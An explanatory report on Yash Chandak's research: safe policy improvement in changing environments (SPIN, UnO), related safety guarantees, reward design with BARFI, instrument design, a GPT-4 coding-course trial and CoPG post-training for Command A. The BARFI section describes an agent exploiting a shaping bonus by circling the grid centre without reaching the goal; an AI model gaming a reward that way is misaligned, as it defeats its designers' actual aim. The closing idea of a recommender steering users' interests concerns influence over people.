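The gains are normalised improvements over the old policy. When the system didn't change, SPIN gained less than the stationary method because it allows for trends that aren't there. When the system did change, SPIN gained more than twice as much as the stationary method and had far fewer violations. Forecasting without the safety test produced similar gains but about six to eight times as many violations.

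These figures are averages over 1,000 combinations of settings, not the best results, which makes them more convincing than Prognosticator's. They also changed little when the team split the training and test data differently or searched for the highest forecast instead of the highest lower bound. In these tests, SPIN's violation rate stayed between 3.6% and 7.1% whenever the system changed.

The diabetes simulation was a harder test because the patient's oscillating body parameters affect glucose through nonlinear equations, so nobody knows the exact shape of the performance trend. SPIN's violation rate again stayed near 5%, while the stationary method violated the condition too often whenever the patient changed. The two methods had similar average gains. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the stationary method occasionally found better policies than SPIN but lost the benefit by also deploying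 policies worse than the original treatment.

The stationary method was less safe when the world changed slowly than when it changed fast. It treats any trend as noise, so fast change makes its intervals wide, few candidates pass the test, and the old policy usually stays in place. Slow change makes the intervals narrower, but they still describe the past average, so policies that used to be good and no longer are can pass. Chandak and colleagues conclude that slow changes can be more "deceptive", contrary to the common view that assuming stationarity does little harm when change is slow. The harm is presumably still negligible below some speed, since the method had no violations at speed 0.

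### How strong is the guarantee?

Chandak and colleagues prove that SPIN's intervals approach the chosen confidence level as the number of past episodes grows. The proof doesn't guarantee that level for any particular number of episodes, such as a patient's first 100 days. It also assumes that episodes are independent, which isn't strictly true in SPIN's loop because earlier data determine which policy collects later data. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions, and this label probably fits SPIN better than "Seldonian".

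The violation rates of 6.4% and 6.6% were about a third above the target. One possible cause is that SPIN adds new episodes to its old test set to get narrower intervals, although ideally each safety test would use only new data. Chandak and colleagues argue that the error from this reuse can be negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming stationarity, and their results support this. But none of the variants they compared used new data for every test, so it's unclear how much of the excess comes from reuse. Another possible cause is that the team deliberately included curves too simple to fit the trend.

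The 5% risk applies to each update, not to a whole course of treatment. If a pump switched policies 20 times with an independent 5% risk each time, the chance of at least one harmful switch would be about 64%.

SPIN's guarantee doesn't cover change that the system itself causes, which is the problem OPEN addresses. The team also warns that SPIN may be unsafe if performance changes abruptly, and that violations may increase if users have to estimate the old policy's action probabilities from data. All the tests were simulated, and real patients may change in other ways, so the team writes that "caution is warranted while quoting results from these simulation experiments".

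### Protecting against bad days

SPIN protects only the expected return. Two insulin policies can have the same average return even if one produces steady days and the other mostly excellent days with an occasional dangerous one. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (NeurIPS 2021) addresses this with UnO, a method that estimates the whole distribution of returns.

Importance sampling normally reweights the returns themselves. UnO instead reweights the count of episodes with a return at or below some value v:

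F̂(v) = (1/n) Σ ρ_i · 1[G_i ≤ v]

where ρ_i is the importance ratio of the whole episode and 1[G_i ≤ v] is 1 if the return is at most v and 0 otherwise. Suppose four days had returns of 2, 5, 8 and 9 and ratios of 0.5, 1, 2 and 0.5. Half of the recorded days had a return of 5 or less, but the estimate for the new policy is (0.5 + 1)/4 = 37.5%. Repeating this for every v gives the full distribution, from which a user can calculate the variance, any quantile or the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average return over, say, the worst 10% of days.

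To get bounds, UnO calculates confidence intervals for F at several values of v. Because F never falls as v rises, these intervals also limit F between those values. For example, if fewer than 10% of days have a return of 4 or less, then fewer than 10% have a return of 3 or less. Together, the intervals form a band that contains the whole true distribution with the chosen probability. The lower bound on any quantity is its lowest value across all distributions in the band, so all the bounds hold at the same time.

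UnO often produced guaranteed bounds on the variance with about a tenth of the data needed by an earlier method designed only for the variance. It still needed more data to bound the variance and the conditional value at risk than to bound the median, because the first two depend on rare extreme returns.

For changing environments, UnO assumes that each point of the distribution follows a smooth trend and forecasts it with the wild bootstrap. In a recommender simulation with 1,000 past episodes, this version gave a more accurate band for the next episode than the version that assumes stationarity. The stationary version's band failed to contain the true distribution when the system changed. Like SPIN's bounds, the bounds from the forecast are approximate. UnO can also handle a sudden shift, such as using a treatment on a different population, by widening the band. That guarantee is exact,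 but the user must know in advance how far the distribution could move.

UnO has the usual problems of importance sampling, and it only evaluates policies. SPIN uses its bounds on the average to improve a policy, but Chandak and his co-authors left doing the same with UnO's bounds to future work.

### Safety guarantees since SPIN

Some recent methods have stronger guarantees than SPIN but assume that the environment stays the same. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) caps how much more likely a new policy can be than a safe one to take any given action. Raising the cap moves the resulting policy from nearly the safe one to nearly the new one. The algorithm starts with a low cap and uses data from the safe policy to find how far it can raise the cap without exceeding the user's risk tolerance. Its guarantee holds for a finite amount of data, whereas SPIN's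 holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity. But the method corrects only for the change of policy, not for changes in the environment.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the Seldonian procedure to language models tuned on people's judgements of their answers. Its guarantee similarly requires the prompts that users send after release to have the same distribution as those in training. The paper leaves other cases to future work.

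This kind of assumption can matter a lot in practice. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated diabetes patients. Policies that met the safety limits in training often broke them on new patients. The team then added a shield, which uses a learned model of the patient to block unsafe actions. For strong algorithms, it increased the time that patients' glucose stayed in the healthy range by 13–14%. However, the shift here is between patients, not within one patient over time.

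*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) gives a probability bound for a shield when hidden features of the environment shift. The method predicts the next state with a margin of error, adjusts that margin as new errors come in, and uses it to decide which actions are safe. Unlike SPIN, which checks whole policies, it checks individual actions. The bound depends on the margin staying accurate as the environment shifts.

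*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) is relevant to both of SPIN's gaps, change caused by the system itself and risk that builds up over many updates. It analyses repeated updates in environments that react to the system's behaviour. One theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that no update in a series increases the system's cost. If each of ten updates has a 0.5% chance of failure, that probability is at least 95%. The theorem applies only while the error in each update is small compared with the system's remaining distance from its best operating point.

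## What has Chandak worked on since his doctorate, and what has he said about AI risk?

Since his doctorate, Chandak has worked mostly on problems other than changing environments, including how to design rewards, how to measure the effect of advice that people can ignore, and how to train language models. In several of these papers, he looks for ways to learn from old data without the long products of importance ratios that made his earlier methods so noisy.

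His internship at Google DeepMind led to *Representations and Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Singular Value Decomposition*, which dblp lists under the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper uses singular value decomposition, a technique for finding the main patterns in a large table of numbers, to address two standard problems: how a system should represent its situation and how it should explore.

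### When helpful rewards mislead

A designer who wants a robot to reach a goal can reward it only when it gets there. This describes the aim exactly, but the robot may wander for a long time before it gets any reward to learn from, so designers often add smaller rewards for signs of progress.

*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can go wrong. In one of its examples, an agent moves around a grid and gets a reward of 100 for reaching a corner. The designer adds a reward of 50 for entering the centre square, which is on the way. An agent that passes through the centre once on its way to the corner collects 150, but one that keeps stepping in and out of the centre collects 200 after four entries without reaching the corner.

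The usual remedy is *potential-based reward shaping*. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), and the agent receives an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) when it moves from s to s′. If γ is 1, the agent loses as much by leaving the centre as it gained by entering, so it gains nothing by going in circles. The extra reward doesn't change the best policy. However, Gupta and colleagues prove that shaping has no effect on the average update of a policy-gradient algorithm and can make the updates noisier. The scores also can't depend on actions, so a designer can't use them to recommend an action in a given state.

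The team's own method, BARFI, learns how much of the designer's advice to use:

r_φ(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) · r_p(s, a) + φ₃(s) · r_aux(s, a)

Here r_p is the original reward, r_aux is the designer's addition, and BARFI adjusts the three φ terms. It does this at two levels. At the inner level, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the blended reward r_φ until the policy settles. The outer level then scores that policy by the original reward alone and looks for a better blend:

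maximise J(θ(φ, γ)) − λγ

where θ(φ, γ) stands for the settled policy's parameters and λ is a constant. If the bonus at the centre sends the agent in circles, J is low and the outer level reduces the bonus. In the grid example, BARFI learned to penalise entering the centre.

BARFI's −λγ term favours a small discount factor, which makes the inner algorithm short-sighted. A short-sighted learner can do well only if the reward identifies good actions almost immediately. The term therefore also favours keeping good advice over ignoring all of it.

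The outer level also has to know how the settled policy would change if the blend changed, and retraining for every possible blend would take far too long. Gupta and colleagues use the fact that a settled policy's average update is zero. It must still be zero after a small change in φ, which gives

dθ/dφ = −H⁻¹A

where H is the rate at which the update changes with the policy and A is the rate at which it changes with the blend. They approximate H⁻¹, so the cost grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

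They compared BARFI with shaping and with simply adding the two rewards. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and 500 is a perfect score. In MountainCar, it drives an underpowered car up a hill, and the best scores are close to 1.

| | CartPole, good advice | CartPole, bad advice | MountainCar, good advice | MountainCar, partly good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
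| Adding the rewards | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Shaping | 9.0 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI did slightly worse than simple addition when the CartPole advice was good and far better when it was bad. Simple addition is a fairer comparison than shaping, whose results look reversed because the advice was about actions, which the original shaping guarantee doesn't cover. An agent that earns a bonus of 1 for the right action at every step gets γ − 1 from the shaping term, or −0.01 if γ is 0.99, so good behaviour brings a small penalty each time.

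BARFI treats the original reward as the truth. It can correct a misleading bonus but, like SPIN, not a mistake in the original reward.

### Learning from advice that people can ignore

An AI tutor can suggest extra practice but can't make a student do it. Comparing students who practise with those who don't would be misleading, because keen students may practise more and score higher anyway.

Researchers can get around this by randomly encouraging some students, for example by email. Suppose the students who get the email score 1 point higher on average, and the email raises the share who practise by 20 percentage points. The effect of practice on the students it persuaded is 1/0.2 = 5 points. The email is an instrument, like the ones in OPEN. The calculation works only if the email has no effect on scores other than by getting students to practise.

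In *Adaptive Instrument Design for Indirect Experiments* (2023), Chandak, Shankar and colleagues ask which encouragements to send when the number of participants is limited. If an email persuades only 5% of students rather than 20%, the calculation divides by 0.05 instead of 0.2. This multiplies the noise by four, so the experiment needs about 16 times as many students for the same precision.

Nobody knows in advance which emails will work on whom, so the team's method, DIA (Designing Instruments Adaptively), sends the first batch at random. It then uses the results to find a better mix of emails for the remaining participants, and updates the mix after each batch. The best mix is the one that minimises the expected squared error of the final estimate.

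To find it, DIA has to measure how much each participant's record affects the error. It uses *influence functions*, a statistical tool that approximates these effects from a single estimate, which avoids redoing the whole estimate with each record left out in turn.

DIA must also evaluate a new mix using data collected under an old one. Importance sampling would multiply one ratio per participant, which with thousands of participants is far worse than multiplying the pump's 24 hourly ratios. Because the order of participants doesn't matter here, Chandak and colleagues instead discard records at random until the rest look as if the new mix had produced them. Suppose the old mix sent emails A and B to 50 people each, and the new one would send A 80% of the time. Keeping all the A records and a quarter of the B records leaves about 62, of which 80% are from A. Since this shrinks the dataset,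 the method assumes that the best mix for a small dataset is also the best for a large one, which the team argues is reasonable.

The team ran DIA on two artificial problems and on a simulator built from TripAdvisor customer data, which they used to estimate how membership affects revenue. DIA was 1.2 to 10 times as accurate as sending every encouragement equally often. The gains were largest with a moderate number of encouragements, because a very large number made the best mix too hard to learn from the same amount of data.

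DIA assumes that the effect of each encouragement stays fixed. If students begin to ignore an email after seeing it several times, its effect changes, which is the kind of problem Chandak's dissertation was meant to solve.

### A chatbot in a coding class

Chandak also co-wrote *The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024), which reports a 2023 randomised trial in Code in Place, a free online programming course. The trial included 5,831 students who were still active after the first week. The team gave 3,581 of them access to GPT-4 through a chat page in the course and told them about it by email. The other 2,250 received neither the access nor the email. Nine days later, all students could take an optional four-hour exam.

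Only 14.2% of the students with access used the chatbot before the exam. Yet 44.1% of the group with access took the exam, compared with 48.4% of the control group. This difference of 4.3 percentage points remained statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of statistical tests. Homework completion in week 6 also fell by 4.6 points. The team had not expected this, because new features in the same course had previously raised engagement.

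The students who used the chatbot probably don't explain the drop. For the whole group's rate to fall by 4.3 points, their own rate would have had to fall by about 30 points (4.3/0.142). But 62.4% of them took the exam, so their rate without the chatbot would have been an implausible 93%. More likely, the announcement discouraged some students who never opened the chatbot.

Nie and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that it made programming jobs seem less secure. The drop was largest among students aged 23 to 40 and those with some coding experience, which fits this idea. But students with access who had given a job as a reason for taking the course were almost as likely to take the exam as the others (43.4% against 44.7%).

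The evidence on learning is weaker. Among students who took the exam, those with access to the chatbot averaged 87.0 and the control group averaged 86.1. About a fifth of the exam-takers with access had used it, so dividing the 0.9-point difference by that share, as in the email example, gives an effect of roughly 4.5 points for users. When the team used a model to fill in the scores of students who skipped the exam, the estimate rose to 6.86 points, with a 90% interval from 0.3 to 14.1, but this wasn't statistically significant after correction.

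This estimate also assumes the announcement affected scores only through use of the chatbot. Nie and colleagues consider this reasonable, and students who had access but didn't use the chatbot scored about the same as the control group. However, the announcement seems to have changed who took the exam, which makes any comparison of scores less certain. The claim in the paper's subtitle that access "increased adopters' exam performances" is stronger than the evidence supports.

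In the poorest countries, access seemed to raise participation instead. There, 42.3% of students with access took the exam, compared with 27.5% of those without. But these groups had only 111 and 69 students, and this result wasn't significant after correction either.

In a survey after the course, only about 2% of students said they had used ChatGPT outside the class. A control group like that would be hard to find today, so a new trial might well give different results.

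### From Stanford to language models

Chandak was already working on general-purpose models at Stanford. He co-wrote *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper on training a model to make decisions from examples given in its input. On his older home page, he writes that the same model can be cautious when it has only recorded data and exploratory when it can interact. The page also lists an unfinished project on theorem proving and code generation, where the feedback is often richer than a single score.

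At Cohere he worked on post-training, the stage in which developers tune a language model after its initial training. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy π, and π(y) is the probability that it gives answer y to a prompt. The reward R(y) might come from a model of human preferences or from a test of whether generated code works. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its original version, π_ref:

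R_β(y) = R(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

A larger β keeps the model closer to the original.

Standard policy-gradient methods need the model to keep generating new answers during training, which takes a lot of compute. Importance sampling lets them use old answers, but its ratios are noisy, and calculating them requires knowing how likely each answer's source was to produce it, which is unknown for answers written by people.

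Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, avoid these ratios by comparing pairs of answers to the same prompt. Their method, CoPG, is equivalent to minimising

( R_β(y) − R_β(y′) )²

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards of 1 and 0, the original model gives each half the time, and β is 1. The best policy under the penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β), so it gives the better answer about 73% of the time. The regularised rewards are then 1 − ln(0.73/0.5) ≈ 0.62 and 0 − ln(0.27/0.5) ≈ 0.62. They are equal, so the loss is zero, whoever wrote the answers and however often each appears in the data.

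Flet-Berliac and colleagues prove that the best policy is the only one that optimises their objective, provided the data source can produce every answer the original model can. A real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of those answers, so the proof doesn't guarantee the same result in practice.

If all the answers come from one source, each training step follows the direction

average of ( R_β(y) − R̄_β ) · ∇ln π(y)

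where R̄_β is the average regularised reward in the data and ∇ln π(y) is the direction that makes answer y more likely. In ordinary policy gradient, the number subtracted from the reward only reduces noise, so many choices work. With data from another source, it has to be this average. Without it, a poor answer with a positive reward could become more likely just because it's common in the data.

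The team tested CoPG on a toy problem and on summarising text. In the summarising test, they treated a learned reward model's score as the ground truth. This is a sensible way to check whether the method maximises a given score, but it can't show whether people would prefer the summaries.

### Command A and later methods

Cohere soon used CoPG for Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters. In the technical report, *Command A* (2025), the company says it used CoPG whenever it had a reward function to optimise, on both stored and fresh answers. With only fresh answers, CoPG is equivalent to an existing method, Reinforce Leave-One-Out.

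Cohere used reinforcement learning to train six specialist versions of Command A, for code, safety, retrieval, maths, multilingual use and long documents, and then merged them. Maths and code had rewards that a program could check, while safety training used pairs of answers with one marked as preferred. Chandak is one of very many authors, and his clearest link to the model's training is the CoPG paper. Command A is the newest work in the September 2025 version of his dblp list.

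Other researchers have since built on CoPG or found drawbacks in it. *ShiQ* (2025) describes it as treating a whole answer as one decision, and proposes an alternative based on equations that link the value of each step to that of the next. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) argues that CoPG could be less efficient on standard training software because it has to compare answers with each other, while the software saves memory by splitting a batch into small pieces, sometimes with a single answer in each.

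Later work supports the theory. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) study a broad class of methods that train on another policy's answers. They prove that the best policy can be a resting point of such a method only if the method either uses the full product of importance ratios, which is impractical for long answers, or combines the penalty for leaving the original model with the right baseline, such as the average regularised reward. CoPG's training step has the same form as the second option.

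Cao and colleagues also find a weakness in this combination, which is that their guarantee requires data that cover every policy the learner might consider. Shifting the baseline by a constant can make the learner more cautious. It then does about as well as a good policy as long as the data cover that one policy.

### Chandak on AI risk and high-stakes uses

Chandak has made no known public statements on catastrophic AI risk, AI regulation or governance, and his technical papers and job at Cohere don't show his views on these subjects. On his website, he lists his interests as foundation models, decision-making and formal reasoning.

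In the introduction to his dissertation, Chandak discusses the risks of automated treatment for diabetes, sepsis and HIV. He argues that when the stakes are this high, the consequences of wrongly assuming that the world doesn't change "may be unacceptable". He also gives driving assistance as an example of a changing problem, because drivers respond differently to a warning system depending on how often its past warnings were right.

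The closing chapter lists problems he hadn't solved by 2022. A system in a changing world can't explore once and then rely on what it learned, so it needs a careful way to explore again. His methods also need better tests for choosing the shape of a trend, and importance sampling still makes them noisy in long episodes.

He also suggested combining recorded data with a partial model of the environment. The 2023 paper on reusing old data does something similar.

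Chandak's most ambitious suggestion follows from OPEN, which only evaluates policies. He proposes that a system could use its influence on the environment to control how that environment changes, and he calls doing this safely and reliably an open problem. The robot would walk more to spare its motors, for example, and a recommender system could steer how its users' interests develop.
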